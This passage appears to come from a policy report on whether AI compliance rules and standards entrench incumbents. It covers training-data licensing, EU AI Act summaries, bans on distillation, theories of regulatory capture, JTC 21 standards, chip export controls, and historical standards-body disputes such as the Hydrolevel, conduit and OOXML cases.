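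The largest payment so far was a legal settlement rather than a licence fee. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors over the unauthorised use of about 500,000 books, as *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) notes. That is about $3,000 a book, and C's research budget would cover only 20,000 books at that price. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in the week it announced the settlement, but an entrant facing the same claim would probably have gone bankrupt.

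But Anthropic's settlement was over pirated copies. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and that developers could lawfully buy printed books and scan them. Under that ruling a developer needs a lawful copy but not a licence. If second-hand books cost $10 each, 500,000 of them would cost $5 million plus scanning, which C could afford. Another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta that month but wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Whether V checks for proof of purchase or for a licence may therefore matter more to entrants than anything else in the rule.

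A data owner can also be a competitor. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search tool with material derived from Westlaw, the legal database of Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in early 2021, citing the cost of the case. In February 2025, a court ruled that the copying was not fair use. Under a rule requiring licences for training data, an owner in that position could refuse to license its data.

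Licence rules could thus entrench the companies that can pay, but there is little sign that those companies sought them. OpenAI urged the White House in March 2025 to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material. The main supporters of licensing are authors and publishers, who stand to be paid. Any entrenchment would be a side effect of protecting them, and regulators would have to weigh it against the harm authors would suffer without any protection.

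### Exemptions for models already on the market

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the copyright policy and a public summary of training data, took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 111 of the Act as adopted gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models put on the market before that date. A company that released a model in July 2025 therefore had two years to bring it into compliance, while one that released its first model in September had to comply at once. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

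Developers of older models have a reasonable case for leniency. Many did not keep records of their data, and a commitment made afterwards is weak evidence, since a developer could build a tree in 2027 from whatever dataset looked best. The Commission's guidelines therefore do not require developers to retrain old models where they cannot undo past decisions, or to recover missing information if the burden would be disproportionate, but developers must disclose and justify the gaps. California's stricter training data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022.

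Few of today's leading models predate August 2025, so the delay itself now protects little. Incumbents could gain more by using an exempt model to make training data for a new one. Suppose an incumbent trained model M₀ on unlicensed books in 2024, and a later law requires licensed training data only for new models. The incumbent has M₀ write a billion pages of text and trains M₁ on them. It can license every page to itself, so M₁ passes the licence rule, although much of what M₁ learned came from the books. An entrant without an M₀ has to buy licences or use another company's model. To prevent this, the predicate would have to trace synthetic data back to the model that wrote it and apply the rule to that model's training data too.

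### Bans on training with other models' answers

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar terms. These restrictions rest mainly on contract, because the US Copyright Office holds that copyright does not protect material generated entirely by AI. They may not bind someone who finds the output in a public dataset and never accepted the terms.

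The dispute sharpened in February 2026, when OpenAI told a US House committee that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was distilling its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Both companies have a legitimate complaint. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability for a small fraction of its cost, investors have less reason to fund the original. Anthropic also argued that copied models may lack the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. That argument supports requiring safeguards on every capable model, however it was trained, but it doesn't justify barring developers with good safeguards from training models on Claude's answers. Using fraudulent accounts is a separate wrong that a law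 could punish without banning distillation.

Turning these terms into a compliance condition would also give incumbents control of the banned list. B would consist of every answer a laboratory's models had ever given, a record only the laboratory has, and an entrant would have to prove that its dataset contained none of them. Because people post chatbot answers online, a developer who had never opened an account could still fail. A developer who deliberately trained on the answers could pass an exact check by paraphrasing them first. Incumbents could keep training on their own models' output. They are the ones asking for this rule, and of the rules considered here, it has the clearest tendency to entrench them.

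For now, entrants can distil open models instead. DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 under a licence that allows distillation, and Meta permits distillation from Llama 3.1 with conditions on naming. How much a ban would hurt entrants depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

### The EU's template for training-data summaries

Article 53 also requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, and leaves the template to the Commission's AI Office. The template, published in July 2025, covers the main public datasets, whether the developer has licensed data, and any marketed models used to generate synthetic data. For web data, developers list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller firms list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For 2 million scraped domains, a larger developer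 would list 200,000 and a small firm 1,000.

The summary does not identify individual works, so a novelist learns only that a developer used a site where the novel might have appeared. The summary also has no proof attached, but a developer could add one by recording the domain and size of every item in its hash tree and proving that the published list matches the totals.

Mozilla and Open Future, a European think tank, published their own draft of the template in 2024. The AI Office's public consultation that year drew more than 400 submissions. Rights holders wanted enough detail to enforce their claims, while developers stressed their trade secrets. After the final template came out, about 40 organisations of authors, publishers and other rights holders complained that the Act's implementing measures, including the template, failed to protect them. The template looks closer to what developers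 wanted, but the legislature had already favoured that outcome. Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be comprehensive instead of technically detailed, and the AI Office should take trade secrets into account.

Whatever the developers gained, the template does little to keep new firms out. It requires less of small firms, and a list of the domains a leading laboratory scraped is useful to anyone building a rival dataset. Incumbents benefit more from what they can still keep secret than from the paperwork.

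## How companies and governments influence AI rules

The EU's template for training-data summaries suited developers, but a favorable outcome is weak evidence that they captured the process. Economists and political scientists have several theories of how capture works, and each requires different evidence.

### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something an industry can buy. The state can bar new competitors, restrict substitutes and fix prices, which companies cannot do for themselves. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and earns five companies $30 million each. The customers lose $200 million and the companies gain $150 million, but nobody organises a campaign over $2, while each company can afford a team of lobbyists. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its regulation,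 which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

One of Stigler's tests was on a numerical limit much like a compute threshold. In the early 1930s, American states set very different maximum weights for trucks, officially to protect roads. Stigler found that states with many farm trucks allowed heavier loads, as did states where rail freight travelled long distances and trucks were less of a threat to the railways. States with better roads also had higher limits, so road protection explained part of the pattern too.

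Applying Stigler's test to AI would mean comparing thresholds across many jurisdictions to see whether they follow the strength of the local industry. California, home to several leading developers, has a threshold ten times the EU's, which fits that pattern. But this is weak evidence, because Stigler had dozens of states to compare and California took its number from a White House order.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), explained capture by what the regulator knows. In their model a legislature employs an agency to inspect a company. The agency sometimes finds proof that the company's costs are low, which would justify lower prices. It can hide this proof but cannot forge it. If hiding it is worth Δ to the company, and each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the company 1 + λ dollars because open bribes are illegal, the company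 can offer at most Δ/(1 + λ). The legislature must therefore reward the agency for disclosure by

s ≥ Δ / (1 + λ).

Suppose a regulator's silence is worth $30 million to a company, and the company must spend $3 to give the regulator $1 of benefit, perhaps through promises of future jobs. The regulator's reward for reporting what it knows then has to be at least $10 million. The legislature can also reduce the value of silence by choosing rules under which the company gains less from the regulator's ignorance.

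For AI, the hidden fact might be a dangerous capability that the official test misses. Evidence of this kind of capture would show that an agency or evaluator knew of the gap, kept quiet and benefited. A compliance proof would not expose the gap, because it shows the regulator only whether the model passed.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Whoever alleges capture should say what the public interest requires and be open to challenge on it. They should also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the move and did something that plausibly helped to cause it. For a predicate, that means arguing for a better threshold or test, then tracing the worse one to a company's proposal. Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which companies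 weaken rules instead of using them to keep out rivals.

### Evidence from AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers work on, and 13 named advocacy. Ten named academic capture, such as researchers' dependence on company funding, and nine named information management. Seven named cultural capture, in which officials defer to people of high status, and seven named influence through the media.

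The experts worried mainly that influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. These outcomes are closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers against competitors that Stigler described. But the number of experts who named a channel of influence in the interviews doesn't measure how much that channel changes the rules.

American agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule. Legal scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this channel of influence in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

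Companies cited sources less often than most other groups. Comments from governments, universities, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests a division of labour between them.

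This evidence against information capture through public comments is not strong. A company can describe unpublished tests of its own models without citing anything, and those tests may be what an agency most wants to know about. As Tran and colleagues point out, companies also have far more access than other groups to lobbying, the media and congressional hearings. The study measured what commenters supplied, not what the agencies did with it. Earlier research it cites on 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

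Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use privacy and safety techniques partly to shape how the law applies to them. Encryption, synthetic data and federated learning (training a shared model on data that stays on users' devices) can help a company claim that its data processing falls outside privacy law. Companies can also adopt evaluations and watermarks voluntarily, and legislators may later use these schemes as the starting point for binding rules.

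This argument applies to compliance proofs too. Suppose a law requires developers to prevent serious misuse, and a developer offers a cheap, private proof that its model refused 99 per cent of the requests on a fixed list. A regulator with no other tool may come to treat that proof as compliance. But the proof could also protect real secrets and inform the regulator better than a company's unsupported word. Yew and Judge show that a technique can serve a company's legal interests, but not that the company built it for that purpose.

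### How a European standard gains legal force

The EU's AI Act states many duties in general terms. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Private organisations write the harmonised standards that fill in the detail.

The process starts when the European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has been working since 2021. National bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. Interested parties can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, and then the national bodies vote. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request and, if it meets both, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

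From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, as the European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The law treats the provider as compliant with the duties that the standard covers. The standard would therefore supply ready-made criteria for a compliance proof, and proving that a system meets them would also prove presumed compliance with the law.

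The Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. The European Parliament and member states can object after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. If the standards process fails, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself.

JTC 21's standards concern high-risk systems, while the Code of Practice covers general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that independent experts chaired the Code's drafting and more than a thousand people and organisations took part, but that the Act gives model providers the leading role. It also reports concerns that leading American companies had privileged access near the end of the drafting, citing an article that Oueslati co-wrote.

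### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count the committee's members. Its report, summarised in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), identified 143 people. Of these, 55 per cent worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), and 9 per cent came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four members each. Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations, and a large company can sit on several of the national committees that prepare each country's position.

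The count was incomplete, since the European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). If there were 200 experts, including all 143 in the count, companies and consultancies could make up anything from 39 to 68 per cent of them, depending on the 57 who were unidentified. The Commission acknowledged at the time that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

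A year later the European Commission cited a survey from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right, depending on how consultants are counted. If consultants count as independent, companies make up only 38 per cent of the 143 members in Corporate Europe Observatory's analysis. But some consultants work for clients they do not name. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, several interviewees described apparently separate experts who backed the same point and later turned out to be working for the same large technology company. Outsiders cannot check who answered the Commission's survey or how they described themselves, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

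Headcounts are also a poor measure of power because national organisations cast the final votes. Who leads the drafting may matter more. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A trade union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund this participation through grants averaging €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards and €1.37 million a year to ANEC, a consumer organisation, for all their standards work.

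### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice regards harmonised standards as part of EU law, and that following them can in practice be a company's only way to show compliance.

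The European Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it, so the Court's reasoning did not extend to drafts and minutes. The Commission also rejected the suggestion that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it does not apply to the request for affiliations, because publishing an expert's employer excludes nobody. On disclosure, the Commission mentioned the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

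In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring but considered transparency unresolved. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her suggestions for how the Commission could press the standards bodies for more openness.

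The finding clears the Commission's supervision but does not settle whether companies have skewed the standards in their favour. When the inquiry began, there was no finished text to judge. When the Commission replied, the Official Journal had not referred to any harmonised standard for the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues give the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the high-risk standards. They call the delay a key reason why the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

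### Applying the capture test to JTC 21

Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, a definition of the public interest, is fairly easy to meet here because the AI Act defines it as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Their second requirement is a standard that falls short of that interest, and the best candidate so far is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation. In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risk to people. A provider could therefore prove full compliance with the standard and still have ignored the people its system harms. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that large technology companies promote international standards that often conflict with the Act.

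But the Commission resisted industry influence by ruling that this standard was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. It also reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

The Commission's review may not fix a subtler weakness in the standard on accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the standard offers metrics and methods but no minimum score, so each provider decides what is accurate enough. The Commission's checklist for such reviews calls for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the final text still has no minimum score, a proof of conformity would certify that a system met a threshold its provider had chosen.

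The confidentiality rules most hinder proof of the last requirement, intent and action. An outsider would need to know which expert proposed a clause and who was paying that expert. The minutes are private, the online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent. This secrecy prevents critics from proving capture and the committee from disproving it.

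### The case for industry's role

The Commission's defence of industry's seats is reasonable. Writing a test that works on real systems takes people who have built them, and most of those people work for companies. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and rules that engineers cannot follow would not protect anyone. Industry's majority of seats does not show that it got its way, and companies on the same committee often want different things.

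In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) worries less about capture by technology companies than about lobbying by other groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, hospitals, schools and media companies. These groups could lobby a central AI regulator to slow the technology down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review AI output. Ball accepts that regulated firms often shape rules to suit themselves, without corruption, because regulators depend on their expertise. But he writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades" and have tended to work around existing law instead, as Amazon did with antitrust.

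Some events count against Stigler's account. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models, which would have made it harder for new companies to enter the market. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 also fits Ball's account better than Stigler's, since its light requirements would have shut out few rivals.

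Ball's claim is therefore compatible with most of the evidence on company influence, including the interviews by Wei and colleagues. Companies that do not want barriers against rivals may still want weak rules, or none. For predicates, company lobbying is more likely to produce a pass mark that everybody can meet, which would protect incumbents only where it preserved an advantage they already have.

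### States as incumbents

Governments have more direct control over conditions than companies do, and a leading state can write them to preserve its lead. The clearest case is the American limit on exports of AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. The first version restricted chips that combined high computing power with a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, a version of its A100 with the connection cut to 400. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection test and relied on computing power and its density on the chip. The measure is

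TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per operation).

The US export-control score multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. This avoids the problem in California's SB 53, which counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under a cut-off of 2,400. But the score ignored memory speed, which matters for running models, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the United States required a licence for the H20 as well.

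American companies had different interests in these limits. Nvidia wanted to sell chips and opposed tighter controls, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, supported them. Strict limits also did not guarantee strict enforcement. Ball notes that Congress has not given the agency in charge the money or computer systems it needs.

The limits are openly intended to keep China behind, and American officials are meant to serve the American public, so entrenchment is a more useful concept here than capture.

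Governments can also influence AI rules less visibly, through international standards. Under World Trade Organization rules, members must base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective for their purpose, so a definition agreed by an international committee can end up in national law. The United States runs the secretariat of the main international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC's SC 42. The committee's chair in early 2025 was a vice president of Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 cited such efforts as a reason to counter Chinese influence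 in international bodies. Holding a chair or secretariat doesn't prove influence, just as a company's seat on JTC 21 doesn't, and other governments can refuse the resulting standards, as the EU did with ISO/IEC 42001.

A treaty on AI would give the leading states their best opportunity, since they would have to sign it for it to work. Suppose state L has 10 million chips like the H100 and state F has 6 million like the H20. They agree to limit their computing power and to prove that they have done so. These invented figures show the outcome under three rules:

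| Rule | L keeps | F keeps | L's advantage in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current holdings | 10 million | 6 million | 11 to 1 |
| At most 6 million chips each | 6 million | 6 million | 6.7 to 1 |
| Equal total TPP | 0.9 million | 6 million | 1 to 1 |

The middle rule leaves L far ahead even though it looks equal, partly because L's export limits determined which chips F could buy. It would be the easiest rule to check compliance with, because an inspector only has to count chips.

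The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for a condition that is precise, easy to check and permanently unequal. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that condition, and no other country ever can. Many states without nuclear weapons signed anyway because they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology and disarmament negotiations, and because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb. For similar reasons, an AI treaty that fixed today's leaders in place might be worth signing for countries that are behind. Those countries would have most influence over its terms before they signed, when they could still insist on a date for revising the limits or a share of the benefits.

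## Company influence in standards bodies

JTC 21 keeps its minutes private, so outsiders cannot tell which expert proposed a clause. Lawsuits and formal appeals made that kind of information public in three older disputes, over a boiler safety code, an electrical wiring code and a file format for office documents.

### How a standards body decides

Private organisations write most technical standards. By 1984 more than 420 of them had issued about 32,000, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* in the wiring case. Many government regulations refer to these standards, and a product that fails one can be illegal to install or hard to insure.

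Somebody proposes a text, and a committee of volunteers, many of whom work for the companies concerned, revises it. Under the directives of ISO/IEC, the two main international standards organisations, a text can pass through a working draft, a committee draft and a draft International Standard. Committees aim for consensus, which means that no important party still opposes the text on a substantial point. A wider membership then votes. After publication, a committee answers questions about what the text means. A company can act at every step:

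| Step | What a company can do |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Submit a description of its own product |
| Drafting | Pay staff to attend or to chair the committee |
| Vote | Recruit new members who will vote its way |
| Interpretation | Ask a leading question, or write the answer |
| Appeal and revision | Oppose a rival's appeal and delay the next edition |

### The boiler code

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so boilers have a device that cuts off the fuel. In the 1970s the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler code, adopted by 46 states, that required the device to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for decades, used a float that sank with the water. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, used a fixed probe with a short time delay, because boiling water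 surges and a brief dip would otherwise shut the boiler down.

The delay was compatible with the code if the probe sat high enough. If the water falls at a rate *r* and the device waits for a time *d*, the probe has to be at least

h = r × d

above the lowest visible point. At an invented rate of 1 centimetre a minute and a delay of 30 seconds, that is half a centimetre.

In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, a large customer of McDonnell & Miller. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how McDonnell & Miller responded. John James, a vice president of the company, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it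 to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who was allowed to answer without consulting the subcommittee if he called the reply unofficial. He wrote that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

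Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and complained. In June 1972, just over thirteen months after the letter, ASME confirmed that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers still avoided the company. ASME investigated after the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974 and concluded that its officials had acted properly. James's part in drafting the question became public only in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

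Hydrolevel sued that year. Before the trial, it sold all its assets except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. A jury found ASME liable too, and in 1982 the Supreme Court agreed, six to three. ASME eventually paid $4.75 million. The dissenting judges objected that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole society to ruinous damages. The majority replied that only ASME could supervise the people who spoke for it. By then ASME had begun publishing its answers to technical questions, and publishing them had already exposed a few that needed correcting.

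The Hydrolevel case meets Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. In a 1973 memo, the company praised James for influencing committees "to 'legislate' in favor of M&M products" and linked this to a market share above 70 per cent. An official misreading of the code was enough to shut Hydrolevel out, with no change to the code itself.

### The electrical code

The National Electrical Code lists the kinds of conduit (protective tubing for wires) that builders may use. It allowed steel conduit, which made up almost all conduit sales. In 1978 Carlon, a division of Indian Head, proposed adding a flexible plastic conduit that it said was cheaper to install. The plastic raised a real safety concern because it could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

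The code's publisher, the National Fire Protection Association, had safeguards against domination by one industry. The Second Circuit's *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987) explains that no interest could hold more than a third of the seats on the expert panel that reviewed a proposal. The panel first rejected Carlon's conduit, then approved it in December 1979 after further tests. But the last step was a simple majority vote of whoever attended the annual meeting, where no such limit applied.

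Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Allied recruited 155 of them, including its salespeople and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 of the recruits' expenses. Group leaders directed the votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The motion to send the proposal back to the panel passed by 394 to 390. Without the 230 recruits, it would have failed by 390 to 164.

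None of this was secret at the meeting, but Carlon's representative had learned only in mid-April 1980 that members could send a proposal back from the floor. That was too late to sign up new voters for May, because voters had to have been members for 30 days. The association's directors rejected Carlon's appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Carlon sued, and a jury awarded $3.8 million, which American antitrust law triples. The trial judge set the award aside, ruling that the companies had in effect been lobbying legislatures, which the antitrust laws permit. The appeal court restored the award, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two.

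According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a company may argue from accurate evidence before a standards body or lobby governments directly, but it risks liability if it fills a private standards body with voters who share its financial interest. The jury found that Allied had acted partly from a sincere belief that the plastic was unsafe, so honest concern and a wish to block a rival can lead to the same vote. The association admitted plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, so the steel companies' victory kept it out for one edition in the smaller buildings and two in the larger ones.

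### Microsoft's document format

By 2006 ISO had approved OpenDocument, a file format for office documents backed by Sun and IBM. Some governments wanted to buy only software that used an open standard, which threatened Microsoft Office. Microsoft offered its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to Ecma International, an industry standards association. The committee that worked on it included Apple, Intel, the British Library and the US Library of Congress. In December 2006 Ecma submitted the result to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure. The format itself was the criterion for compliance, and its specification ran to about 6,000 pages.

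Under the fast track, national standards bodies had a month to report conflicts with existing standards and five months to vote. Approval required two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members (the countries with full rights on the joint committee) and no more than a quarter of all national votes against. In September 2007 the draft met neither condition, with 53 per cent in favour and 26 per cent against, according to Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007).

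The subcommittee for document formats grew from 23 members to 48 in under a year, according to *P Country Upgrades Continue*, a post on a standards blog. *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*, from the same blog, reported that eleven countries upgraded to participating status shortly before the ballot closed and that all eleven voted yes. In Sweden, 23 organisations joined the national body as late as the day before its vote. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that many had strong links to Microsoft, which had offered some companies "market assistance".

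Microsoft's *Open XML* gives a milder account, in which one employee wrote to two partner companies mentioning marketing and extra support, then withdrew the message within hours. Microsoft said the message had not affected the vote and that IBM had been recruiting opponents. The Swedish body cancelled its yes vote and abstained. According to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007), its stated reason was procedural, apparently that it had traced two votes to a single source.

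ISO then held a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008 to deal with just over 1,000 separate issues, drawn from the 3,500 comments that had come with the votes. South Africa's standards body later complained that delegates had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 proposed responses and settled the rest by blanket voting. The heads of ISO and IEC answered, in a memo that Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces, that the delegates had approved this method by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions.

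Enough countries then changed their votes for the draft to pass. ISO (2008) reported 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against. *Office Open XML Officially Approved As International Standard* (Mara, 2008) gives the participating members' vote as 24 to 8, excluding nine abstentions. Counting the abstentions would have put support at 24 out of 41, or 59 per cent, short of two-thirds.

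Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against ISO's adoption of OOXML. South Africa objected that large multinationals could influence many national bodies and so outvote legitimate concerns. None of the appeals won the support it needed to go further. The European Commission questioned several national bodies about alleged irregularities, according to EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO*. *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* describes how work in subcommittee SC 34 came to a halt, because ballots needed half of the participating members to vote and many of the new members never did.

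OOXML is a weaker example of exclusion than the other two. The standard barred nobody from selling software, and OpenDocument remained an ISO standard, though its backers lost the advantage of having the only approved format. Countries also had legitimate reasons to vote yes, since billions of files already existed in Microsoft's formats. NIST, the US government's standards agency, backed the text after the Geneva revisions. The case is better evidence of how easily a company can gain votes in a system where every country's vote counts equally and late arrivals can take part immediately.

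### What studies of committees have found

Scandals that reach court are a biased sample, so ordinary committees are worth studying too. The IETF is the easiest to study because it works in public, and anyone can join its mailing lists. Its working groups seek "rough consensus" without formal votes, so there is less to gain from packing a meeting with supporters.

Timothy Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, asked why the IETF took longer to finish standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. In Simcoe's model, committee members compare the current draft with what they might get by holding out. An engineer with nothing to sell gains nothing by waiting and accepts a good draft early, while a company whose product depends on a different design has a reason to hold out. Simcoe found that working groups with a larger share of private-sector participants took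 longer to finish standards, which companies have to follow if they want their products to work together. They did not take longer over documents that the IETF publishes only for information. This suggests that the delays came from fights over who would benefit, since harder engineering would probably have slowed both kinds of document.

Simcoe and David Waguespack's *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011) uses an accident to measure how much a prominent author's name helps a draft. For a time, when the IETF received unusually many drafts, its announcement emails replaced some authors' names with "et al." Drafts by prominent authors did less well when the email hid their names. The names alone could explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication between prominent and lesser-known authors. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed a screening and received closer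 scrutiny. An unknown developer would therefore have the best chance in a process that guarantees every proposal a careful reading.

Companies seem to benefit from taking part in standards bodies. Rudi Bekkers, René Bongard and Alessandro Nuvolari (2011) studied which patents became essential to W-CDMA, a third-generation mobile phone standard. An essential patent covers something that every compliant product must do, so its owner can charge the whole industry. The owner's involvement in the standards process predicted which patents became essential better than the patent's technical value did. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) found that companies contributed more to the specifications of the same family of mobile standards when they also worked with other committee members in outside consortia. An entrant that can afford only one seat may therefore have less influence than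 a company that meets the same people in several other groups.

Small companies also benefit from taking part. In *Scanning the Commons?*, Waguespack and Fleming (2009) found that start-ups that participated in the IETF were more likely to go public or be bought. Attending the meetings helped a start-up whether or not its own technology was endorsed, probably because the founders learned where the industry was heading and met potential partners. But better-funded start-ups can afford more travel, so some of the difference may have existed before they joined.

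### Standards that helped entrants

In 1993 the World Wide Web's strong competitor was Gopher, an already popular system from the University of Minnesota for browsing documents over the internet. Both had public specifications. That year the university announced fees for some users of its Gopher server software. In April CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, put its own software in the public domain and promised that nobody would have to pay to use the web. Developers moved to the web, and Netscape, a company founded in 1994, soon led the browser market.

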